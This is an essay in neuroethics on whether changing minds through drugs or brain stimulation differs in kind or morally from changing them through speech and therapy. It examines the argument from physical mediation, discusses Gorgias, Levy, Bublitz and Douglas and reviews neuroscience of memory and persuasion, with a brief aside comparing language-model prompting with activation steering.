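# Physical mediation and the distinction between direct and indirect influence on minds

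## Direct and indirect influence on minds

Writers on the ethics of neuroscience usually call speech, evidence, training and surroundings indirect means of changing a mind, and drugs, electric current and surgery direct means. They disagree about whether the two groups differ deeply, since all of these means seem to work by changing the brain. In treating anxiety, a direct and an indirect means can aim at the same result.

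Adults with generalised anxiety disorder worry persistently about many things and find it hard to stop. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) issues guidance for doctors on treating the disorder. Its *Generalised anxiety disorder and panic disorder in adults* (2011) recommends a choice between an intensive psychological treatment and a drug for patients whose anxiety seriously disrupts their lives or who have not improved with self-help. The choice depends on the patient's preference, because NICE found no evidence that either treatment is better. The psychological treatment can be cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist helps patients notice anxious thoughts, question them and test them against what actually happens, usually over 12 to 15 weekly hour-long sessions. The drug is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), which leaves more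 of the chemical messenger serotonin available between nerve cells. Doctors should consider sertraline first and warn patients that drugs tend to cause side effects and withdrawal symptoms.

During the consultation for NICE's *2020 surveillance of generalised anxiety disorder and panic disorder in adults* (2020), one stakeholder called that last judgement misleading and pointed to evidence of larger effects for drugs. *Psychotherapies for Generalized Anxiety Disorder in Adults* pooled 65 studies with 5,048 participants and found that cognitive behavioural therapy outperformed usual treatment and was the only psychotherapy with lasting benefits. Kopcalic and colleagues reviewed the trials of SSRIs in 2025. According to *Antidepressants vs Placebo for Moderate to Severe Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, a summary of their review, six people have to take an SSRI for one more of them to reach a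 50% response on a standard anxiety scale than would have done so on a placebo, though every trial carried a high risk of bias. These results support the claim that each treatment can reduce anxiety, but they don't show which works better, because the therapy trials used usual care as the comparison and the drug trials used a placebo.

Suppose two patients become equally calm. One spent three months challenging her worries with a therapist, and the other took a tablet every morning. Therapy also changes the brain, so changing the brain does not by itself distinguish the two treatments. It is much less obvious what else might.

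### Definitions by example

A direct intervention changes a mind through drugs, electric current, magnetic fields, light or surgery, while indirect influence works through speech, evidence, training, experience or surroundings. The standard examples in the literature fit these lists. The introduction to The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Focquaert & Schermer*, an online debate among philosophers about improving people's moral capacities, classifies SSRIs, neurosurgery and deep brain stimulation (current delivered to a chosen region through implanted electrodes) as direct and yoga as indirect.

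Defining "direct" by a list of examples is less convenient than stating what makes an intervention direct, but it avoids settling the dispute in advance. If "direct" meant "acting on the brain", and every influence on a mind acts on the brain, then conversation would be direct too and the distinction would disappear. Defining "direct" as "bypassing a person's capacity to reason" would build a moral objection into the word. It would also fit badly the patient who reads about sertraline, weighs the side effects and decides to take it. Christoph Bublitz, one of the commentators in the symposium, makes a similar point when he says that a person can reflect on the effects of a drug just as rationally as on those of cognitive behavioural therapy. Examples can identify a subject before anyone can explain it, as when chemists collected samples of gold long before anyone knew about atomic number.

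This way of drawing the distinction leaves the boundary unclear. The same introduction groups a good diet with yoga as something that affects moral decisions indirectly, yet a meal reaches the brain through the gut and the blood, much as a tablet does. Coffee and alcohol are hard to classify for the same reason. Any account of the difference between direct and indirect influence has to include food in one category or the other and justify the choice.

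### Supervenience and identity

The idea that a changed mind requires a changed brain is based on a relation that philosophers call supervenience. McLaughlin and Bennett define it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005). They say that one set of properties, A, supervenes on another set, B, if no two things can differ in their A-properties without also differing in their B-properties. Their example is a perfect forger who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy is a forgery and sells for less, but it must have the same shapes and colours as the original, because nobody can alter those without altering the canvas's molecules. The shapes and colours therefore supervene on the physical details, but the price does not.

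Donald Davidson brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1970, when he suggested that an object cannot change mentally without changing physically. If he was right, each of the two patients must have changed physically in becoming calm. But a physical difference need not bring a mental one. Two people may feel the same pain while the fine details of their brain activity differ, and a brain can presumably undergo many small changes that don't affect what the person thinks or feels.

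Taken this way, supervenience is a modest claim, and nearly everyone accepts some version of it. Even a Cartesian dualist, who thinks the mind is non-physical, can hold that laws of nature tie mental changes to physical ones. Philosophers disagree about how strong the tie is. David Chalmers, for example, thinks that a "zombie", an exact physical duplicate of a conscious person with no experience at all, is possible in principle even though the actual laws of nature rule it out. This disagreement matters little for comparing therapy with drugs, since both work under the actual laws.

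Supervenience has two more important limits. First, some facts about a mind may depend on more than the brain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a hallucination and an accurate perception that involve exactly the same brain activity, so that only the state of the outside world makes one of them a hallucination. Relief from anxiety is not an obvious case of this sort, but the example is a reason to state supervenience as the claim that any mental difference requires some physical difference, not necessarily one in the brain. Second, supervenience links a person's mental condition to their physical condition but leaves open how they came to be in it, so two people could arrive at the same calm by very different routes. Showing that the routes are alike requires a further premise about causes, which the argument from physical mediation is meant to supply.

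The identity theory of mind, which U.T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J.J.C. Smart developed in the 1950s, makes a stronger claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, it holds that experiences "just are brain processes, not merely correlated with brain processes". Place compared this to lightning. "Lightning" and "motion of electric charges" differ in meaning, and people recognised lightning for thousands of years without knowing any electrical theory, but the flash is an electrical discharge. In the same way, "pain" and "brain process" could differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing.

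Hilary Putnam raised the best-known objection to the identity theory in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain. If pain were identical with one kind of physical state, all these creatures would have to share that state whenever they were in pain, but their nervous systems are very different. This is an objection to identifying each kind of mental state with a single kind of brain state. It is compatible with supervenience, which allows pain to have one physical basis in humans and another in octopuses, as long as neither can stop feeling pain without some physical change. So a person can reject the identity theory and still think that therapy and sertraline both had to make a physical difference.

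### Three questions about the difference

The claim that there is "no real difference" between talking a person out of their fears and medicating them may mean that the two kinds of influence do not differ at all, that they differ without a sharp boundary, or that the difference does not matter morally. People often confuse these claims and can mistakenly treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

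People who claim that direct and indirect means of influencing minds do not differ usually mean that there is no *principled* difference between them. A principled difference would be a feature that the standard examples of direct intervention share, that the standard examples of indirect influence lack, and that explains why people sort the examples this way. The means plainly do differ in some ways, since therapy requires conversation and taking a tablet does not.

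A distinction can be real without having a sharp boundary. No particular minute divides day from night, but noon and midnight are still clearly different. Similarly, coffee and breakfast may show that the boundary between direct and indirect influence is blurred, but there are still clear cases on either side.

The sharpness of a distinction does not determine its moral importance. A doctor can give some drugs by mouth or by injection. The difference is sharp, but few people would think injections wrong in themselves. Maturity comes by degrees, yet it matters a great deal to whether a person's consent counts.

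The distinction between direct and indirect influence may also matter only because it tends to accompany something else. Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer, whose paper The Brains Blog symposium discusses, hold that it is useful only so far as it tracks how actively the person takes part. Cognitive behavioural therapy requires effort over time, while deep brain stimulation requires very little, and they think that passive interventions are more likely to change someone's identity radically or without the person noticing. Elizabeth Shaw replied that what matters is whether people get the chance to reflect rationally on the intervention. Simon Gaus doubted that active methods guarantee this, because people who do yoga or receive a moral education are often not aware enough of the effects to reflect on them.

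### Gorgias on speech and drugs

The comparison between words and drugs dates back at least to the fifth century BC, when Gorgias, an orator from Leontini in Greek Sicily, wrote a speech in defence of Helen, whom the poets blamed for going to Troy with Paris and causing the Trojan War. He argues that she went because the gods and fate decreed it, because Paris took her by force, because speech persuaded her, or because she was in love, and that she doesn't deserve blame in any of these cases.

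Gorgias compares speech to drugs in his treatment of persuasion, in a passage that Barnes (2022) prints in Greek and English in *Gorgias on Speech and the Soul*. He says that the power of speech is to the soul as drugs are to the body. Different drugs draw different fluids out of the body, and some end sickness while others end life. Similarly, he says, some speeches cause pain, delight or fear, some give courage, and some bewitch the soul with an evil persuasion.

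Gorgias compares the effect of speech on the soul to the effect of drugs on the body, without claiming that they act on the same thing. The modern argument goes further by holding that both ultimately act on the brain. How sharply Gorgias separated soul from body is open to interpretation. He describes speech as having a tiny, invisible body, and Łapiński (2025), in *Dusza, ciało i potęga słowa w Pochwale Heleny Gorgiasza*, argues that the *Encomium of Helen* explains persuasion by proposing a unity of body and soul. On Barnes's reading, words reach the soul through opinion, much as visible things reach it through sight, which would mean that this early comparison already gives speech its own route to the soul.

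Gorgias also concludes that the persuader did wrong and that Helen, like a woman carried off by force, did not. It is hard to tell how closely he meant to liken persuasion to force, because the Greek text is corrupt at the crucial point. Kathleen Freeman's summary of Gorgias's *Encomium on Helen* (1948) equates persuasion with abduction, whereas the translation in Macmillan's *Encomium of Helen* gives it the form of necessity but not the same power. Gorgias also ends by calling the speech an amusement for himself, so it is safer to credit him with the comparison than with a theory.

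### The question in neuroethics

Psychiatric drugs and brain stimulation turned the comparison into a practical question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neuroethics* traces wide interest in the field to a meeting organised by the Dana Foundation in 2002, where the columnist William Safire said the field included the "unwelcome invasion of and worrisome manipulation of the human brain". Much of the debate since then has concerned healthy people who want to think better. Many students, for instance, take methylphenidate (Ritalin), a stimulant prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, to help them study. Defenders of such enhancement reply that education also aims to improve students' thinking and does so by changing their brains, so they see no principled difference between a lesson and a pill. Opponents point to medical risks, unfair advantages for those who can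 pay, and the worry that success without effort is worth less.

The stakes are higher when somebody other than the patient wants the change. In the discussion below the symposium on The Brains Blog, Focquaert asked whether a state could ethically offer offenders surgery that destroys brain tissue to treat heroin addiction, as an alternative to prison. Focquaert thought not, because the operation was not the least invasive treatment available, there was no data on whether it worked, and its side effects were likely to be severe. These are strong reasons, but they would not apply to a safe, mild and proven procedure. If direct intervention is wrong in itself, there should be an objection even to that procedure.

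### Terms for language models

A similar question arises with language models, whose internal numbers engineers can read and alter. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The *prompt* is the text a user or developer gives it to work from. Its *weights* are stored numbers, set by training, that determine how it computes. Its *activations* are the internal numbers it computes while processing a particular text, so they vary from prompt to prompt while the weights stay the same. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights through further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. *Activation steering* leaves the weights alone and adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. Prompting and steering both work through the activations, although prompting looks like talking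 to the model and steering looks more like using an electrode.

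## The argument from physical mediation, premise by premise

The argument against a principled difference between talking to people and medicating them starts from the fact that both change the brain. It has six steps.

1. Every mental state depends on a brain state.
2. So no mental state changes without a change in the brain.
3. Every influence on a mind, speech included, first acts as a physical process.
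4. So persuading someone is a way of altering their brain.
5. If direct interventions and indirect influence both alter brains, they do not differ in kind.
6. A moral difference between them would need a difference in kind.

Anyone who accepts all six premises must conclude that direct interventions as such are morally no different from indirect influence. One treatment may still be riskier or weaker than another, but on this argument there is no moral difference apart from their risks and results.

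### Who asserts which steps

The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz gives the clearest statement of steps 1 to 4, though he rejects the conclusion. His comment is printed in *Moral Enhancement* (Focquaert and Schermer 2015), along with a reply. Bublitz writes that every mental state has a neuronal correlate, a brain state that goes with it, and that nobody can alter one without altering the other. At the physical level, he thinks, "all there is are causal processes" that begin at some source and end in a changed brain, whether the source is a therapist, a drug or an electrode. He thinks it makes no substantive difference whether a doctor talks of raising serotonin or of lifting a depression, or whether a trauma therapist talks of treating a memory or its trace in the brain. Focquaert and Schermer agree with him on all of this.

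Bublitz doesn't go on to step 5 himself. He describes a camp in neuroethics that argues that all interventions alter brains and minds, so old and new means don't differ intrinsically and should be treated alike. His summary of this view, which he opposes, is the closest anyone in the exchange comes to the full six-step argument. He credits the camp with exposing weak arguments on the other side, but thinks some differences may remain. His own proposal relies on the senses and on how much control people have over what reaches them that way, and he admits that all such distinctions, "mine included", face serious problems.

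Hank Greely, a law professor, asserts the conclusion of step 5 outright. Focquaert and Schermer, who disagree with him, quote him as writing in 2008 that he sees "no qualitative difference between acting directly to change a criminal's brain" with drugs, surgery, deep brain stimulation or vaccines and "acting indirectly" through punishment, rehabilitation, cognitive therapy or parole conditions, provided that the direct means are "proven safe and effective" and both serve "similar ends". In this sentence Greely compares the two groups by their purpose and doesn't appeal to the physical route they share.

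Bublitz cites the philosopher Neil Levy's book *Neuroethics* (2007) for the view that people should treat old and new means alike. Levy's own wording, as quoted by Focquaert and Schermer, is more cautious. He holds that we "ought to treat them on a par" unless we can identify "ethically relevant differences between internal and external interventions and alterations". Levy himself begins one chapter, *Changing our minds* (online 2010), by describing "two basic ways" to change someone's mind, the traditional one being to present evidence and argument. In the next chapter, *The presumption against direct manipulation* (online 2010), he argues against a "presumption in favor of traditional means of changing minds".

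Levy's reasons also differ from those in steps 1 to 4. In *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, Heinrichs (2017) sets out two versions of Levy's principle. The strong version rests on the extended mind thesis, the view that a mind can include things outside the skull. Levy infers from this thesis that altering the "external props used for thinking" is ethically on a par with altering the brain, other things being equal. The weak version doesn't rely on the thesis, and treats the two kinds of alteration as on a par only to the extent that our reasons for objecting to one also apply to the other. In *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation*, Douglas imagines a barista who slips a hunger-suppressing drug into a dieting customer's drinks. If the only thing wrong with this is its secrecy, the weak version implies that an equally secret change to the customer's surroundings would be just as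 wrong.

The strong version conflicts with step 2. In the best-known example of an extended mind, from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man called Otto has a failing memory and relies on a notebook he always carries. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, someone could change one of his beliefs without changing his brain, by altering an entry while he slept. That is impossible if step 2 is true. So Levy can reject one of the argument's premises and still reach a similar conclusion about direct and indirect means.

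Levy comes closest to step 5 in the article *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, which denies that interventions in the brain are especially problematic just because they are internal. Heinrichs quotes him as doubting that such interventions are "fundamentally different from more traditional ways of altering mental states". Levy went further in a seminar talk, arguing that the means are morally irrelevant and that what matters is how an intervention affects the person. He added that, for the foreseeable future, indirect interventions threaten people's autonomy far more often and more deeply than direct ones.

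### How little steps 1 to 4 assume

Step 2 follows only if "depends" in step 1 means that mental states supervene on brain states, so that a mind cannot change unless the brain does. It is not enough that a mind needs a brain. A potted fern needs its pot to stay upright, but it can grow a new frond while the pot stays the same. Douglas also relies on supervenience when he describes drugs and electric currents as altering the brain states on which a person's motives supervene.

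Some philosophers resist step 2 for beliefs because of Otto's notebook, and some resist it for perception because of the case of the perfectly matched hallucination. But for the argument to work, step 2 only has to hold for the changes people actually argue about, and nobody thinks that a patient in therapy stops being anxious while her brain stays exactly as it was.

Step 3 identifies what makes the brain change, which the earlier steps leave open. A speaker's voice sets the air moving, the air moves the listener's eardrum, and cells in the inner ear turn the movement into nerve signals that travel to the brain. Bublitz slightly overstates the point when he writes that the first effect of any intervention is a physical process in the brain. A voice moves the eardrum, and a tablet dissolves in the stomach, before either affects the brain. The argument requires only a physical route that ends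 in the brain, and speech takes one, which is why earplugs muffle it.

Even a dualist can accept most of this. Descartes thought the soul was immaterial, but he held that nerves carry movements from the sense organs to a small gland in the brain, where they affect the soul. A dualist of his sort may reject step 2, because she thinks the soul can weigh an argument without any matching event in the brain. She will still agree that hearing the argument changed the listener's brain, and that the brain has to change again for the listener to say "you've convinced me". That is enough to make persuasion a way of altering brains, so insisting that people are more than their brains does not answer the argument.

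Only experiments can show how large or lasting these changes are. But steps 1 to 4 are enough to answer the common complaint that drugs and electrodes change the brain, since a conversation changes it too. Focquaert and Schermer concede that sorting interventions by whether they target the mind or the brain is "ontologically meaningless", meaning that it marks no difference in what exists or what gets changed.

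### The gap at step 5

Step 5 doesn't follow, because sharing one property doesn't rule out a difference in kind. Suppose Ben wheels a bicycle from Anna's shed to his own. This is a gift if Anna told him he could have it, and a theft if he took it without asking. The bicycle could travel down the same street at the same hour in either case, so someone who tracked only the bicycle couldn't tell which had happened, but gifts and thefts are still different kinds of act. Similarly, a meal and force-feeding both deliver nutrients to the body, but they differ in kind, as a prisoner on hunger strike would recognize.

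These parallels show that step 5 is a bad inference, but they don't show that the two groups of means really differ. In both parallels the difference is consent, which does not separate direct interventions from indirect influence. A patient can agree to take sertraline, and small children agree to very little of what their parents teach them.

A parallel about process is closer to the dispute. One pupil works out seven times eight, and another copies the answer from a neighbour. Both willingly write 56 in the same ink. A teacher who wants to know whether they can multiply still has good reason to treat the two answers differently, because the pupils reached them in different ways.

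In their reply to Bublitz, Focquaert and Schermer defend their distinction by explaining that "direct" and "indirect" refer to the process by which a change comes about. Talking therapy, drugs and deep brain stimulation may all relieve the same anxiety, and may even leave similar traces in the brain, but they are very different processes. Focquaert and Schermer can therefore accept everything up to step 4 and reject step 5 without contradicting themselves. Whether the differences between these processes matter is a separate question, and they and Bublitz disagree about the details.

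The argument seems to work only if "kind" changes its meaning between steps 5 and 6. If all things that alter brains count as one kind, step 5 is true by definition, but step 6 is false, because things of one kind can differ morally, as gift and theft do even though both are ways of acquiring a bicycle. If a difference in kind instead means a principled difference, a feature that explains why people sort the standard examples as they do, step 6 is more plausible. But step 5 then needs evidence that no such feature exists, and the fact that both groups alter brains is not evidence of that. Even on this second reading, step 6 is open to doubt, since differences of degree, such as differences in maturity, can matter morally too.

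Heinrichs finds a similar gap in Levy's strong principle. Levy's inference from "part of the same mind" to "ethically on a par" is no safer than the inference from "alters the brain" to "the same in kind". Even if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, it doesn't follow that interfering with it is as bad as interfering with his brain, unless everything that contributes to the workings of a mind has an equal claim to protection. Levy's principle depends on this unstated premise. Heinrichs thinks there are serious reasons to doubt it, and asks whether taking the notebook away would really be on a par with destroying the part of Otto's brain that lets him remember to use it.

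### An honest argument and a blow to the head

If step 5 were sound, it would prove too much. A blow to the head alters the brain and can change what a person remembers or believes. By step 5, then, it does not differ in kind from an honest argument, and by step 6 there is no moral difference between them. The same reasoning would erase other distinctions, such as the one between lying and telling the truth, since liars and honest speakers both alter their listeners' brains by moving air.

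A defender can answer that the blow is worse because of its effects, since it hurts, may cause bleeding and usually leaves people thinking less well. This reply is fair, though limited. As Bublitz points out, everyone in the debate agrees that different means have different effects and side effects. Levy's talk doesn't commit him to treating the blow and the argument alike, because he judges an intervention by how it affects the person.

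Testing that reply requires a harmless blow. Suppose a painless tap on the head leaves a juror certain that the defendant is innocent, which is what she would have concluded from a day of evidence. Most people would still object to a verdict reached this way. A defender might say that the tap does have a worse effect, because the juror now holds a belief that she can't justify to the other jurors. But the tap could also give her vivid false memories of the testimony, so that she can justify her verdict as fluently as anyone. It is then hard to find anything wrong with her present state of mind, considered on its own, that explains the objection. The problem seems to be how she reached her verdict, since the tap would have convinced her just as firmly if the defendant had been guilty. Someone who holds that means never matter has to deny that this is a problem in itself, or count the history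 of a belief among its effects on the person.

Lawyers can make a similar mistake with brain evidence. *From Neuroscience to Law* (2020) argues that a neural correlate of a defendant's behaviour shows nothing by itself about responsibility, because all behaviour depends on the brain and the same excuse would be available to everyone. Neural evidence becomes useful when there is independent evidence that the defendant lacked control, because a court can then look for differences in the brain between this case and cases of normal control. The article also distinguishes natural rewiring from external interference with ordinary brain function, although both are physical changes.

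If every influence on a mind alters the brain, then the fact that an influence alters the brain can't distinguish it from any other. Nor can it show that two influences are alike in other respects. Some critics of psychiatric drugs complain that the drugs change the brain, and some enthusiasts reply that lessons do too, but neither point shows how drugs and lessons compare in other respects.

### Three tests for a proposed difference

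The argument's defenders do better to replace step 5 with a challenge. They can grant that a shared physical route does not exclude other differences, and then ask their opponents to name one. Levy's conditional principle already has this form, since under it we should treat the two groups alike unless we can find a relevant difference. Bublitz describes the other camp's task in much the same way, as identifying the difference and showing that it is morally significant. With the challenge, defenders no longer equate an honest argument with an ordinary blow to the head, because anyone can name the pain and the injury as differences. The challenge is also harder to dismiss than the original argument, because opponents can't answer it by pointing out a fallacy.

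An adequate answer has to pass three tests.

1. The proposed difference sorts the standard cases correctly.
2. It does not presuppose dualism.
3. It could matter morally.

A line between direct and indirect influence has to put the standard examples of each on the correct side. Light counts as a direct intervention only when someone shines it on brain cells rather than into the eyes. Coffee and breakfast may fall on either side, since people were already unsure about them. Artificiality, one of the candidates Bublitz lists, fails this test because opium is a direct intervention that comes from a poppy, and a textbook is an indirect influence that comes from a printing press.

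The test concerning dualism excludes any distinction between direct and indirect influence that works only if mind and brain can change separately. The obvious example is "therapy changes the mind and drugs change the brain", a reading that Focquaert and Schermer rejected for their own distinction. However, people can still talk about beliefs, effort or reasons without failing the test. *From Neuroscience to Law* counts it as a fallacy, and ironically a dualistic one, to treat psychological notions as irrelevant merely because they have neural correlates. Someone who reports that a patient weighed the evidence isn't necessarily describing a soul, just as someone who reports that a cheque bounced isn't describing something beyond paper, computers and bankers. Whether reasons can cause anything in a physical brain is a separate dispute, and calling the word "reason" dualist doesn't settle it.

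Douglas shows why the moral test is needed. In one of his imaginary prisons, the superintendent has a visible, odourless spray released in the corridors, which acts on the prisoners' brains to reduce extreme aggression. In another, the superintendent has the corridor walls painted a soothing green, and the sight of them calms the prisoners through some automatic process. Both superintendents announce their plans in advance, neither method poses a health risk, and the two prevent comparable harm. Douglas expects most people to object to the spray, and he addresses his argument to those who do not object to the paint.

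Finding a difference between the two cases is easy, but Douglas wants one "whose moral significance is independently plausible". A difference could meet this requirement if there were a good explanation of why it should matter, or if it made sense of many other judgements that people already make. Without the requirement, anyone could pick whatever happens to distinguish spray from paint and declare it decisive. The list of standard examples would pass the other two tests perfectly, but being on a list is not a reason to object to something.

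In a further case in the same chapter, the superintendent sprays the corridors to stop a virus from spreading. The spray enters the prisoners' bodies, as the calming spray does. It doesn't improve their own condition and has no effect on their minds. Douglas suspects that most people would find it less objectionable than the calming spray. If he is right, the entry of a chemical into the body is at most part of what troubles them, and a distinction based only on whether something enters the body would leave out the part that concerns the mind. But he is relying on his own sense of how people would react, and a survey might find that they object to both sprays equally.

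To pass the moral test, a distinction only has to mark a difference that *could* matter. It might still count for little compared with safety or consent in a real decision about treatment.

If no proposal passed all three tests, how much we could conclude would depend on how thoroughly people had searched. Douglas allows that there may be a morally significant difference between the spray and the paint that critics have not noticed, or that others have noticed and he has not. Steps 1 to 4 also do not favour either of two policies people could follow in the meantime. Under Levy's principle, people would treat the two groups alike until someone finds a relevant difference, while a person who shares the presumption he opposes would stay wary of the newer methods until someone shows that there is none.

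## How words, learning and experience change the brain

The premise that persuading people alters their brains would be true even if the change were tiny and lasted less than a second. Research on hearing, memory and psychotherapy shows what changes in the brain and how long the changes can last.

### From a sound wave to a memory

Suppose a friend tells Maya, "The dentist has moved to Mill Road." The sound moves Maya's eardrum, and three tiny bones pass the movement to the cochlea, a coiled, fluid-filled tube in the inner ear. A membrane runs along the tube. High notes move it most near the entrance, and low notes near the far end. Cells on the membrane carry bundles of fine hairs. When the hairs bend, channels open and let electrically charged particles into the cell, which releases a chemical messenger onto the fibres of the auditory nerve. The fibres respond by firing electrical impulses.

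The impulses pass through relay stations in the brainstem and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and reach the auditory cortex within a few hundredths of a second. Neighbouring areas respond to the speech sounds, and a wider network, mainly on the left side in most people, processes the words and how they fit together. The meaning of the words also affects the brain's electrical response. If the friend had said "Mill Sandwich", electrodes on Maya's scalp would have picked up a different response about 0.4 seconds after the odd word.

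All this activity soon fades. But if Maya goes to the right address next month, some change in her brain must have lasted. Remembering a fact like this depends on the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe, and the tissue around it. In *A New Intellectual Framework for Psychiatry* (1998), the neuroscientist Eric Kandel describes patients with damage there who can't form new memories of people, places or objects but can still learn skills. One of them might get faster at a puzzle over several days yet deny ever having seen it. Such a patient could understand the sentence about the dentist and still go to the old address.

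### How a synapse gets stronger

Most neuroscientists think that lasting memories consist largely of changes at synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another. When an impulse reaches the end of the sending cell, the cell releases a chemical transmitter into a narrow gap. The transmitter attaches to receptors on the receiving cell and makes that cell more likely to fire (or, at some synapses, less likely). A synapse is strong if an impulse in the sending cell has a large effect on the receiving cell. It can become stronger when the sending cell releases more transmitter or the receiving cell gains receptors. The two cells can also grow additional synapses.

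At many synapses in mammals, strengthening requires both cells to be active at about the same time. One kind of receptor opens fully only if transmitter arrives while the receiving cell is already active. Calcium then flows in and sets off reactions that add receptors of another kind, so the next impulse has a larger effect. This lets the brain link things that occur together. Very roughly, if cells that respond to "dentist" and cells that respond to "Mill Road" fire together, the connections between them strengthen, and thinking of the dentist later brings Mill Road to mind.

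Kandel studied a simpler case in *Aplysia*, a large sea snail that pulls in its gill when something touches it. If the touch is harmless and keeps coming, the snail gradually stops reacting. Kandel and his colleagues found that the sensory cells released less and less transmitter onto the cells that move the gill. The effect lasted minutes or hours after one session of ten touches, but more than three weeks after four such sessions on consecutive days. In untrained snails, about 90% of the sensory cells had a detectable connection to the main motor cell. After the longer training only 30% did, and the connections had only partly recovered three weeks later. Other training has the opposite effect, and Kandel reports that it can double the number of endings through which sensory cells pass on their signals.

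These findings don't show whether the changed connections carry the memory or only accompany it. Experiments that interfere with the connections come closer to answering this. In one experiment that Josselyn and Tonegawa review, killing a small group of cells in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, disrupted a mouse's recall of a particular memory. In another, researchers reactivated cells in the hippocampus that had been active during a frightening experience, and the mice recalled it without any reminder. In 2014, according to the review *The Roles of Optogenetics and Technology in Neurobiology*, researchers removed a memory from rats and then restored it by using different frequencies of light to change the connections between neurons. Strengthening connections may also be enough to create a habit. In *Dual Engram Architecture within a Single Striatal Cell Type*, a study from January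 2026, researchers used light to strengthen one pathway in animals' brains and produced behaviour like a relapse into drinking, without relying on any earlier experience of alcohol.

Tonegawa disputes one part of the standard account, that synaptic strength stores a memory, and calls it "dogma" (Medical Xpress, 2017). He thinks memories are stored in the pattern of connections, meaning which cells connect to which. His group found memories that mice could not recall naturally but that survived for at least a week, and that the researchers could "awaken" by treating the cells with a protein that promotes synapse growth. The disagreement matters little to the argument from physical mediation, because both sides think a memory is a physical feature of the brain.

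### Kandel's argument about psychotherapy

Kandel trained as a psychiatrist in the early 1960s, before the snail experiments that earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. Psychiatrists then divided mental illnesses into "organic" ones, such as dementia, and "functional" ones, such as neuroses. The division went back to nineteenth-century pathologists, who found visible damage in some patients' brains at autopsy and none in others. In 1979 Kandel argued that this division was a mistake. A few sessions of harmless touching had disconnected neurons in a snail, a change that the nineteenth-century pathologists could not have seen. Kandel inferred that experience could cause a mental illness by changing connections between neurons, and that psychotherapy, which gives patients new experiences to learn from, could relieve one in the same way.

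According to the 1998 article, learning also affects which genes a nerve cell switches on, and so which proteins it makes, without changing the DNA sequence. Some of these proteins build or remove synapses. On this view, successful therapy changes gene activity in the patient's brain.

Besides the snails, Kandel had evidence from monkeys and from patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one experiment, adult monkeys obtained food by using their three middle fingers. After several thousand trials, the area of cortex devoted to those fingers had expanded, and the area devoted to the other two had shrunk. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts and perform rituals to relieve the anxiety. Part of their caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, is overactive. Its activity falls after effective treatment with either an SSRI alone or behaviour therapy alone,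 in which patients face what they fear without performing the ritual. In one study, it fell significantly more in patients who responded to behaviour therapy than in those who did not.

Only the last of these findings is about therapy, and it comes from scans of how much glucose each brain region uses, which can't show whether any synapse has changed. Kandel's claim about therapy and synapses is therefore an inference from how learning works in other animals. It is a good inference, since therapy that helps for years must leave some lasting trace. But Kandel said only that therapy "presumably" works this way, and he conceded that a neurobiology of psychotherapy was still a long way off.

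A small change in Kandel's wording is relevant to the dispute about direct and indirect means. In 1979 he wrote that when he speaks and someone listens, the machinery of his brain has a "direct" effect on the machinery of theirs. In 1998 he wrote nearly the same sentence about a therapist and a patient, but called the effect "indirect". The biology he describes is compatible with either word.

### Brain activity and persuasive messages

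Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can show which brain regions become more active as someone takes in a message, though it can't show single synapses in a living person. It tracks blood flow, which increases where nerve cells are more active. *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2025) combined the raw data from 16 fMRI experiments, in which 572 people saw 739 messages over 21,688 trials. The messages included health campaigns, crowdfunding appeals and advertisements. The study measured their success by whether the people in the scanner rated them highly or intended to act on them, and by figures such as clicks, donations and views from larger groups outside the scanner.

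More effective messages were associated with more activity in regions that respond when people expect a reward, including the nucleus accumbens, and in regions people use to think about themselves and about what others think and feel, including the medial prefrontal cortex. Activity in these social regions helped predict how a message did with the wider public even after the researchers accounted for what the scanned people had said about it. An exploratory search also linked success to language, emotion and sensorimotor processes. Activity in the emotional regions tracked success with large audiences but did not predict how the messages affected the people in the scanner, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick*.

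The effects were small. The lead researchers told Dolan (2026), in *Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication*, that the effect at the population level had a Cohen's d of 0.22. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. If two groups of messages differed in success by this much, a message drawn at random from the better group would beat one drawn from the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The effect also varied between kinds of message, and the researchers don't yet know why.

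Since the data are correlational, they can't show that activity in these regions makes a message work. A smoker's existing wish to quit, for example, could make them both react more strongly to an anti-smoking advertisement and rate it more highly. Most of the participants came from rich Western countries, and the experiments used different scanners and procedures. The researchers also warn that activity in a "reward" region does not prove that someone felt rewarded.

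The study provides less support for the physical premise than its size might suggest. Even a message that persuades nobody changes the brain activity of everyone who watches it, so finding no pattern would not have counted against the premise. The researchers found that differences in how well messages persuade go along with differences in brain activity, as one would expect if mental differences require physical ones. The scans recorded activity only during the messages, so they don't show what changes remained afterward.

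### Therapy and medication in brain scans

Brain scans taken before and after treatment give better evidence of lasting change, and researchers can use them to compare patients who talked to a therapist with patients who took a drug. Single studies are small, so several teams have pooled them and looked for places in the brain where the reported changes cluster more than expected by chance.

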